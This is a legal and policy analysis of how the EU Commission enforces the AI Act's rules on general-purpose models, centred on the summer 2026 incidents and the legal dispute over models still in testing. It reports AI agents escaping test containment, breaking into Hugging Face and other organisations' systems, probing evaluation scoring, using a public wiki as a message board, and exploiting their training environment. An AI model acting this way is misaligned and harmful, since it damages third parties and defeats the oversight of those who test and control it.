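Press accounts differ on whether the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a single request for information. Euractiv reported that the Commission must send a second request and can impose a fine only if the company ignores that one too. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is punishable on its own. Stan's account fits the Act, because Article 91 obliges the provider to answer and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. But the Act requires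 the Commission to warn in its request only of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, not of fines for failing to answer. The Commission would therefore be wise to send a second, clearer request before fining a company that had ignored the first.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) presented the August requests as following a series of incidents. They did come after the incidents, but the copyright questions were unrelated to break-ins, and the safety questions covered duties that every provider of a model with systemic risk has regardless of any incident.

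The most serious incident became public in July, when OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. During an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills, two of OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

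Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet. By 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth case. In an assessment published that month, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did.

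Two more OpenAI incidents emerged in September. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a German-language wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

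### What the companies reported to the AI Office

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Accounts of what OpenAI and Anthropic reported are incomplete and in one case contradictory.

| Incident | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models hack Hugging Face (disclosed in July) | Yes, by 26 August at the latest |
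| OpenAI agents use DseWiki as a message board (confirmed on 5 September) | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems (May, revealed on 11 September) | None by 18 September |
| Anthropic models enter outside organisations' systems (disclosed from 30 July) | Unclear |

Reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident, perhaps because two outlets understood the Commission differently. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report the incident. The Commission may have been confirming the report about Hugging Face, or OpenAI may have given the AI Office information that Euractiv did not count as a formal report. Euractiv's article is later and quotes a Commission spokesperson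 on RubyGems, but it mentions the wiki only as background, so it does not settle the matter.

Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report arrived. According to an article in The Next Web that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September. Regnier did not accuse OpenAI of being late, but he told reporters that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

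The Act does not define "undue delay" in days. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives providers two to fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model and fifteen for serious harm to property. If the wiki incident was serious under the Act and OpenAI waited weeks to report it, the company probably missed even the longest deadline.

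But OpenAI may not have had to report the incident at all. Hennis (2026) raised this possibility in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the day after the Commission's confirmation. Agents that fill a small wiki with messages are a nuisance to whoever runs it, but that is hardly one of the serious harms in the Act's definition. If the incident did not meet that definition, OpenAI had no deadline for reporting it.

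The Hugging Face hack fits the definition better. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, concludes that OpenAI had to report it but that providers may not have to report future incidents of this kind. Herbosch advises the AI Office as a member of the Commission's scientific panel, but the article does not represent the panel's views.

RubyGems is harder to classify because the facts are in dispute. The Commission spokesperson said on 18 September that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. If the agents only fetched public files, there was probably nothing to report. If they tried to break in and failed, they may have caused no serious harm, but the attempt would be the kind of warning a regulator needs. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, but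 also says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be.

Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident about four months after it happened, which is probably the strongest reason to doubt that companies' own reports are enough. On 16 September, OpenAI published further cases of what it called misalignment, meaning unexpected actions by its models. It also announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

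### The warning of 11 September

At the Commission's daily press briefing on 11 September, the day the RubyGems findings came out, a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Regnier answered more bluntly than Commission spokesmen usually do. "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order," he said, according to an AFP report that Cornelißen quotes. He added that the Commission could evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

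Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls when discussing particular incidents. The statement was a warning about what the law allows. Regnier did not say that the Commission was considering a recall of any model. He said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Regnier also declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. This matters because a recall makes sense only for a model that people in the EU can use. If OpenAI used a version only internally, the Commission could not take it off the market. To order a recall, it would have to show that a version on sale posed a similar risk. Regnier's claim that the Act was now "fully enforced" was too strong, because the Commission had only sent requests for information by then, and the main rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

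A day earlier, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the spring, Anthropic had declined even to meet the agency's officials at short notice. ENISA's tests are not evaluations under Article 92, so the Commission could not fine a company for refusing to give the agency access.

### October: Virkkunen's speeches and the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

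On 9 October Virkkunen opened a special scientific panel meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission also put "monitorability" on the agenda, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the questions covered three topics, the first of which was security, including whether developers run their models in environments from which the models cannot escape. Virkkunen had not mentioned containment in her August interview. The AI Office may have added the question later, or she may have stressed it because of the escapes that summer.

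Five days later, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, the same three subjects she had described in August. She again named no companies.

On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic, reporting that the Commission was investigating them over the break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

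With a formal request, the AI Office chooses the questions, and the company risks a fine if its answers are misleading or incomplete.

Euronews also reported that the panel's experts had told Virkkunen they were concerned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models despite inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices. They were also concerned that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their designers' goals. The meeting was closed, and these concerns are not a published finding of the panel. The concern about unreported incidents seems plausible after the RubyGems incident.

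An unnamed Commission official defended the Commission's power to act on incidents that began in testing, a power some lawyers dispute. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission sent its own formal demands for documents to both companies on the same day, 14 October.

### What the Commission asked about the incidents

The Commission itself named OpenAI and Anthropic on 25 November, two days after the scientific panel's second regular meeting. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies since the October meeting. The AI Office asked about "all instances in which models breached containment", whether the incidents had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

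The first question is the most useful because it avoids the argument over what counts as a serious incident. A provider may have been entitled not to report an episode like DseWiki or RubyGems unprompted, but once the Commission asks for every breach of containment, the provider has to disclose them all. Deliberately omitting one is a separate infringement, committed on the date of the reply. This also applies to incidents from before August 2026, even though the Commission would struggle to fine the provider for the incidents themselves.

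People can still disagree about what "containment" means. OpenAI's models clearly breached it when they left a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers. It is less clear whether an agent breaches containment by posting messages on a public wiki when its developer has given it internet access. A company that wanted to disclose as little as possible could define the term narrowly. The AI Office can prevent this by defining it in the request, where Article 91 already requires the Office to specify what information it wants.

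The question about effects in the EU helps the Commission establish that it has jurisdiction over an incident. Euronews reported that the Hugging Face hack had affected customers in the EU. It is less clear whether any of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered were European. The answers about changed practices could help the Commission decide whether to require further measures, although it would have to evaluate a model before using its ordinary power to demand mitigation.

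### When the two companies received formal requests

Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Anthropic received their first formal requests. Cornelißen noted in mid-September that the Commission had not said whether either company had received one in August. On 9 October, Virkkunen said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models, which suggests that both companies had. But she had said in August that the AI Office had left out some providers with which it was in close dialogue, and Regnier said in September that the Commission was in close contact with both companies, which suggests that they had not.

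Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had already sent the requests about the incidents, but the available accounts of its report give no date for them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg dates the requests to October. The Commission's statement supports Bloomberg's date, because the panel contributed its questions only after 9 October. Euronews and the Commission can both be right if the AI Office sent the requests between 9 and 14 October, or if it sent one set earlier and included the panel's questions in a later set.

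The AI Office therefore most likely sent a general round of requests on 24 August, which may or may not have included the two companies, and in October sent specific questions about the break-ins. If so, it relied on voluntary disclosure about the Hugging Face hack for roughly ten weeks when it could have compelled answers. That is slow for an incident that OpenAI called unprecedented. However, both companies were talking to the AI Office, which could use their documents to ask more precise questions.

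### December: reports that proceedings are near

Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The sources said that proceedings could open in December but that the decision might slip to January. They also said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research activities. Reuters repeated the story the same day, citing Bloomberg, so the wider coverage is not independent confirmation.

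A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, telling Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. This statement shows that both companies had replied, but not whether their replies were complete. It is consistent with Bloomberg's report, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment.

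After opening proceedings, the Commission would still have to send the company preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply before it could find an infringement, so any fine would almost certainly come in 2027 at the earliest. The maximum for a fine imposed in 2027 would probably depend on turnover in 2026, so opening proceedings in December rather than January would make little difference to the amount.

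The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, but Bloomberg's sources apparently did not mention any, so the Commission probably does not consider the matter urgent.

### The powers used by 6 December

| Power | Publicly known use |
|---|---|
| Requests for information (Article 91) | Since 24 August, including to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | None |
| Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | None, only Regnier's warning of 11 September |
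| Binding commitments (Article 93) | None |
| Interim measures (procedural regulation) | None |
| Proceedings with a view to a fine | Not opened, but reported to be near for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Fines (Article 101) | None |

The spokesperson's word "only" is good evidence that, by early December, the Commission had not begun an evaluation or requested a corrective measure for OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence about other companies is weaker because the Commission does not have to announce that it is testing a model or has opened proceedings. It could have taken undisclosed further steps against one of the more than 30 recipients of the copyright questions.

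The AI Office has begun to prepare for testing. According to Mätzler, it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model evaluations. At the meeting on 23 November, the scientific panel discussed the scope of its first work, including evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel was still defining that work almost four months after the power to test models took effect, which suggests that the AI Office was not yet ready to examine a leading developer's model in depth.

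If the Commission finds the two companies' replies insufficient, it can test their models for compliance after consulting the member states' AI Board. Testing might show whether a current model still tries to leave a closed environment, but not how OpenAI and Anthropic set up their own tests in the summer or what their staff knew at the time. For that, the Commission still depends on the companies' records and on anyone willing to talk.

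## The dispute over models that were still being tested

The break-ins of 2026 happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models, and the AI Act exempts much of what a developer does before it releases a model. Any case against the two companies will therefore have to settle whether the Commission can act on harm that a model causes during its developer's internal tests. No court has ruled on this. The question had come up before the break-ins, when Bertuzzi (2025), in *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions*, listed the Act's application "during the development phase" first among the points that troubled companies and their lawyers.

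### What the Act exempts

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two research exemptions. Paragraph 6 exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to a customer or for the provider's own use in the EU.

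Paragraph 6 exempts the model itself as long as its only purpose is scientific, while paragraph 8 exempts only the work done on a model before its release. That work can be entirely commercial. Recital 25, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, expressly includes "product-oriented research, testing and development".

OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly rely on paragraph 6, because they build their models to sell. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, call that exemption "very narrow" and argue that even a university may lose it by uploading a model for others to download. The dispute is therefore mainly about paragraph 8 and the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

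Paragraph 8 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this, for AI systems, as temporary testing for the system's intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. The boundary is vague. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* gives the example of a hospital system that runs on live data without showing anyone its results, which could count as real-world testing.

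The Commission could argue that Anthropic tested its models in real-world conditions, because a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. But Anthropic thought it was running a simulation, and breaking into strangers' computers is not the intended purpose of its products. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only remove an exemption. The Commission would still have to find a duty that Anthropic had breached, and those in Chapter V apply to companies that place models on the market.

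### The case against the Commission

Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, lawmakers did not foresee agents escaping during tests, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, similarly thinks that the duty to report incidents probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face hack because of Article 2(8).

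The Act's wording gives this side a good deal of support. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. Until a developer does that, it is arguably not a provider, and its model arguably does not meet the definition of a general-purpose model. Wernick and Meding, who are mainly concerned about academic researchers, read Article 2(8) as protecting companies' internal research too. They say developers may experiment fairly freely as long as the product complies when they sell it. They also quote a Commission web page that described the Act as "not applicable to any activities related to AI research, testing, and development" before marketing. The page does not bind a court, but a company that had relied on it could use it to contest a finding of negligence.

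The exemption is also sensible policy, because developers need to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and some of those tests are bound to go wrong. Paragraph 8 requires developers to follow other EU law during the tests, and hacking laws and civil liability still apply.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks experts have yet to agree on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model before its release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). He traces the difficulty to the Act's origins as "product legislation". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a related weakness in the Act's tacit assumption that models can be "meaningfully bounded at deployment", which works badly for agents that act on their own.

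### The case for the Commission

An anonymous Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but adding that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Treating a model's escape as a release is reasonable as policy but has little basis in the AI Act's current text. Chapter V covers models that a company supplies on the EU market, not models that only have effects there. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Gori sees a similar issue in EU product liability law, which lets a manufacturer defend itself by arguing that it never meant the product to leave its control. He asks whether "I didn't want this to happen"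 should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it, which is a good question for lawmakers.

The Commission has better arguments under Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks from developing a model as well as from releasing or using it. Lawmakers evidently regarded development as a source of risk. Some duties also arise before release. Once a provider knows that a model's training will pass the computation threshold, it must notify the Commission. Under recital 114, the provider should also evaluate the model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

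The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 build on this by treating the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life. The Commission told Soares that providers' safety duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Signatories to the code of practice likewise promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing it only if they judge the risks acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

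A company would correctly reply that neither guidelines nor a voluntary code can narrow an exemption in the Act. But the scope of this exemption is unclear. Pistillo notes that paragraph 8 could cover all the stages before release, from planning and pre-training to later safety training, or only some of them.

Article 55 and paragraph 8 are easiest to reconcile if the safety duties start when a model is released but also cover its earlier development. A company that sells a model would then have to show that it had dealt with the risks of developing it, but would have no such duty if it never sold or used the model.

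The Commission has another argument that avoids the exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models with systemic risk and must assess the risks of those models properly. If a company's test environment leaks, its assessments of the products it tested there may be unreliable. The break-in would then be evidence that the company broke its duty to assess models already on sale, rather than a violation in itself. This may be what Bloomberg's sources meant when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

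The argument works only if the Commission can connect the failed test to a product, for instance by showing that OpenAI used the same test environment, methods or training for a model that European customers can buy. Evidence that OpenAI was careless with an experimental model would not be enough on its own.

### A model that never reaches the market

If the developer never releases the model and uses it only for testing, the exemption applies in full. Recital 97 would not help the Commission much. Under it, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but the same recital excludes models used solely for research and development before release. The Commission would also have no model to withdraw from sale, and would have to rely on what the incident revealed about the developer's other models.

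A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by shelving a model after it escapes, which is a reasonable incentive for safety.

### A model released after the incident

Suppose a model escapes in July and its developer releases it in the EU in October. By then the developer must have assessed the model's systemic risks and documented its tests. A proper assessment would describe the escape and explain what the developer had changed since. If the developer left out the escape or made no changes, the Commission could treat the October release as the infringement. Doing so would also avoid fining conduct from before August 2026, when the power to fine began.

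The July escape itself is much harder to treat as an infringement. The test would then be unlawful only if the developer later released the model. A company has to be able to know at the time whether it is breaking the law, so a court would probably reject that reading. The duty to report serious incidents raises the same difficulty. It would apply in July on the Commission's view of a model's life, but on a stricter view it would begin in October at the earliest and might not cover earlier incidents.

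### A test version of a model already on sale

The Commission's position is strongest when a developer is testing a new version of a model that is already on the EU market. Under the guidelines, further development by the original developer normally produces a new version of the same model. Testing the new version therefore does not come "prior to" the model's release, and paragraph 8 no longer exempts it. The developer would have to assess the risks of this work, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

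That rule helped developers when the Commission adopted it in 2025, because an old model kept its grace period after an update. In a dispute over a model that was still being tested, it would help the Commission. A developer could still argue in court that the guidelines are wrong and that each version needs its own release date. But that argument would be awkward for a company that had relied on the rule to delay compliance for an older model.

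A developer that had pre-trained a new model from scratch would be in a better position, because the exemption would apply until it released the model, even if it planned to sell the model under an existing name.

### Where the 2026 incidents fit

Two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face hack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the EU's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, presumably because it was not yet on the market. If so, the case against OpenAI over that model depends largely on whether the company released it later. The other model's part in the attack might not be exempt if even one version of that model was on sale in the EU.

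Other facts support the argument about existing products. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that in late May a team at the company saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had also got into other outside environments. These facts suggest a weakness in how OpenAI handled warnings, which could affect its testing of any model.

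The report also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, as The Next Web explains. This may be the most useful finding for the Commission. If OpenAI trained the models it sells in the same way, those models may have learned to do the same, and OpenAI should have assessed that risk before selling them. The documents that the AI Office is now reading may show whether it did.

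Anthropic's position may be weaker because it released the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, in June, in a restricted and a public version. Its September assessment named that model as the one that had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test. If the test took place after the release, and the release included customers in the EU, Anthropic was testing a model already on the EU market. If the test came earlier, Anthropic released the model after the incident, and it would matter what the company knew about the incident by then.

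In the RubyGems and DseWiki incidents, the agents may have been doing ordinary work for the company rather than being tested. Soares describes the RubyGems agents as having escaped from testing, whereas OpenAI called their tasks harmless. If the agents were doing ordinary work, the exemption for testing might not apply, and the dispute would be about internal use.

Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September. According to Soares, a Gemini model taking a cybersecurity test had broken into three companies' real systems. It had searched the internet for information and guessed login details that it took to be part of the test. The Commission has not said that it questioned Google about break-ins. The same legal analysis would apply to Google's case, and much would again depend on which version of Gemini was being tested.

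The Commission has done little to clear this up in public, and declined in September to say which versions of the two companies' models were available in the EU.

### Internal use of unreleased models

Developers' own staff often use a model before anyone else can buy it. They may use it to write code, review security or help develop the next model. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and cites an estimate by METR, the evaluation group, that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but the AI Act has no equivalent provision.

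Pistillo argues that the Act can cover an unreleased model that its developer uses internally. Employees usually use a model through a system that adds an interface, tools and permissions. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, and recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. If a developer gave its Dublin engineers a coding assistant built on an unreleased model, the model would therefore have to meet the duties in Chapter V.

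The argument is clever, but it relies on a recital to extend the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". It also depends on use in the EU, so a developer that let only its Californian staff use the model would have a good defence. Pistillo suggests, however, that the Act might still apply if colleagues in Europe used the system's output. He also considers a broader reading, in which any business use by the provider counts as placing a model on the market, but admits that this would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

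The strongest objection to excluding internal use is that the Act could then cover a simple AI system that a company built for its own staff, but exempt the far more capable general-purpose models that developers use to build the next generation.

Developers might answer that these models are for scientific research and so fall under paragraph 6. To work out what "scientific" means, Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at developing products. REACH limits scientific research to less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises could be scientific, while using a model to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product development. Pistillo concedes that the test of scale is doubtful, because the Large Hadron Collider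 is both enormous and scientific. The test of purpose is more useful, and under it a model that helps to build the company's next product would not count as scientific research.

Internal use could also change the legal position of a model that later escapes from a test. If OpenAI's European staff were already using the model for their work, OpenAI had arguably put it into service before the test. The AI Office should therefore ask who was using each model, where and for what, as well as when OpenAI or Anthropic released it.

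### Asking questions and imposing fines

The Commission can ask about the incidents under Article 91 without first winning this dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers because of the models they already sell, and their handling of a failed test may help to show whether they assess those models properly. In *SEP v Commission* (1994), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could request a document if it could reasonably suppose that the document would help establish whether an infringement had taken place.

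Case law limits what the AI Office can ask. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court annulled a request for information from a cement maker because the Commission's reasons were too vague. The AI Office should therefore explain how its questions about an unreleased model relate to duties that already apply. Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), it can demand facts and existing documents but cannot force a company to admit an infringement. For example, it can ask OpenAI when it learned of the first escape, but not why it broke the law.

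A company risks a fine for giving misleading answers even if the test itself was exempt. If it thinks the whole request is unlawful, it would do better to challenge the request in court. The deadline for that is late December if the AI Office sent its questions in mid-October and they count as a binding decision.

| Situation | Demand information | Restrict or recall the model | Fine the developer |
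|---|---|---|---|
| Never released and used only for testing | Yes, if relevant to models on sale | No | Not for the test itself |
| Released after the incident | Yes | Yes, after release | Possibly, for poor risk assessment at release |
| Test version of a model already on sale | Yes | Yes, if the version on sale poses a similar risk | Possibly, including for poor containment |

Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can evaluate models and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous ones "placed on the EU market". This leaves unclear whether the same powers cover unreleased models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that restrictions would be enough even for released models, because a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. He suggests checking whether signatories keep their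 promises under the code, and clarifying whether regulators could require a provider to limit a model's internet access until it has solved the problem.

### What would settle the question

The Commission could quickly clarify its position by amending the July 2025 guidelines. It could state whether a test version shares the release date of the model on sale, what providers must report about earlier incidents when they release a model, and when internal use counts as putting a system into service. Developers would then find it harder to argue that they had not been negligent. But the guidelines cannot extend the Act to conduct that Article 2 exempts.

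Only the Court of Justice could give a final answer. The question could reach it if OpenAI or Anthropic challenged a request for information or a fine. A national court could also refer the question, for instance if a victim of a break-in sued the developer and the outcome depended on the AI Act. Either route would probably take well over a year.

A ruling might still leave much of the dispute open, because if the case concerned a version of a model already on sale, the judges could uphold a fine without deciding whether Article 55 covers unreleased models. Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Christoph Winter as saying that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Lawmakers could remove the doubt by amending paragraph 8. Its exemption already excludes testing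 in real-world conditions, and they could also exclude tests in which a model gets out of its test environment.

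## How the powers compare with other EU regimes, and whether they deter

Even if the Commission wins the argument over failed tests, it will have fewer powers over model providers than over other technology companies. It enforces three other sets of rules, sometimes against the same firms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes very large online platforms and search engines assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains "gatekeepers", such as the companies behind the main app stores, so that rivals can compete. Competition law prohibits cartels and abuses of a dominant position.

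| | AI Act rules on models | DSA | DMA | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% | 10%, or 20% for some repeat infringements | 10% |
| Periodic penalties | Apparently none | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| On-site inspections | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, even of private homes with a judge's permission |
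| Interviews | No formal power | Yes, with consent | Yes, with consent | Yes, with consent |
| Interim measures | Only in the procedural regulation, on a disputed legal basis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binding commitments | Only on systemic risks, with no express fine for breaking them | Yes, with fines for breaking them | Only in cases of systematic non-compliance, with fines for breaking them | Yes, except in cartel cases, with fines for breaking them |

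The rules on models are harsher on misleading answers. The Commission can fine a model provider 3% of its turnover for one, but the limit under the other three regimes is 1%. The Commission can also examine a model more closely than a platform. The DSA and the DMA let it demand access to algorithms and explanations of them, but neither mentions anything like changing a system's internal state while it runs, as the rules on models do.

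### What the missing tools would add

Based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $392 million under the AI Act, compared with $784 million under the DSA and $1.3 billion under competition law. If a company refused to cooperate, daily penalties would probably matter more than a higher maximum fine. At 5% of average daily turnover, they would equal the 3% maximum fine after 219 days and continue to accumulate.

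Inspections would help most in finding out what a developer's staff knew. The Commission can ask OpenAI for the messages in which its staff discussed the warning signs before the Hugging Face hack, but OpenAI searches its own files for them. In an inspection, officials would search the files themselves.

Inspectors could enter only premises in the EU, but might be able to get documents stored elsewhere. In *Nuctech* (2024), a case under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, the president of the General Court refused to suspend inspectors' demand that a Chinese company's Dutch and Polish subsidiaries hand over employees' emails stored in China. That was only an interim ruling, but it suggests that the Commission could obtain records held in California through a company's Dublin office.

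The other regimes also let the Commission interview anyone who agrees and use the record as evidence. Under the rules on models, officials can still talk to a former OpenAI engineer, but OpenAI could dispute how much weight an informal conversation deserves. Unlike under the other regimes, the Commission also cannot compel third parties to answer questions, so it depends on Hugging Face being willing to describe the attack.

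Interim measures would let the Commission stop the supply of a dangerous model while it investigated, if the courts accept that it could give itself this power.

The AI Act has no general procedure for accepting commitments, which makes cases about documents harder to settle. In May 2025 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's public archive of advertisements broke the DSA. TikTok then offered binding commitments to address all the Commission's concerns, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted them on 5 December 2025, the same day it fined X partly over the same kind of archive. EU Law Analysis (2025) describes such commitments as a settlement that avoids a fine. A developer whose summary of its training data is inadequate cannot settle this way under the AI Act.

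### The fines on X and Temu

The DSA is the best guide to how the Commission might use its powers over models, because the same directorate-general enforces both laws and Virkkunen is responsible for both. By the end of May 2026, 33 months after the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms, the Commission had fined two companies under it.

The first was Elon Musk's social network X. The Commission found that X's blue tick misled users, because anyone could buy a mark that had once meant a verified identity. It also found fault with X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The second was Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had not properly assessed the risk that shoppers would find illegal products on its site.

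| | X | Temu |
|---|---|---|
| First formal request for information | 12 October 2023 | 28 June 2024 |
| Proceedings opened | 18 December 2023 | 31 October 2024 |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | July 2025 |
| Decision | 5 December 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| Time from opening to decision | Almost 24 months | Almost 19 months |
| Fine | €120 million | €200 million |
| Share of annual turnover | Roughly 5% of X's own | About 0.4% of its parent company's |

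The dates for X come from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). That first request was called a "simple request for information", a title the AI Office also used in August 2026, so its staff may have borrowed the form from DSA cases.

X publishes no accounts, so the fine's share of its revenue is an estimate. Press reports put X's 2024 revenue at about $2.7 billion, and the fine was worth about $140 million. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine "lower-than-expected" and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Musk's wider group of companies. The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys* used revenue of $55 billion for Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings. The parent's 2025 revenue was probably somewhat higher, since PDD Holdings (2026) reported RMB 123.9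 billion (about $17.7 billion) for the fourth quarter alone, but the fine would still be close to 0.4% of it.

Musk responded to the fine by closing the Commission's advertising account on X. Pinsent Masons' *European Commission slaps X with €120 million fine* reports that he also called for the abolition of the EU. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three court cases that X, its parent companies and Musk filed on 16 February 2026. But X also complied. In March it proposed changes to the blue tick and, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026), paid the fine while its challenge continued.

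In July the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, particularly its audit provisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, so the fixes may not be complete until January 2027, more than three years after the case opened.

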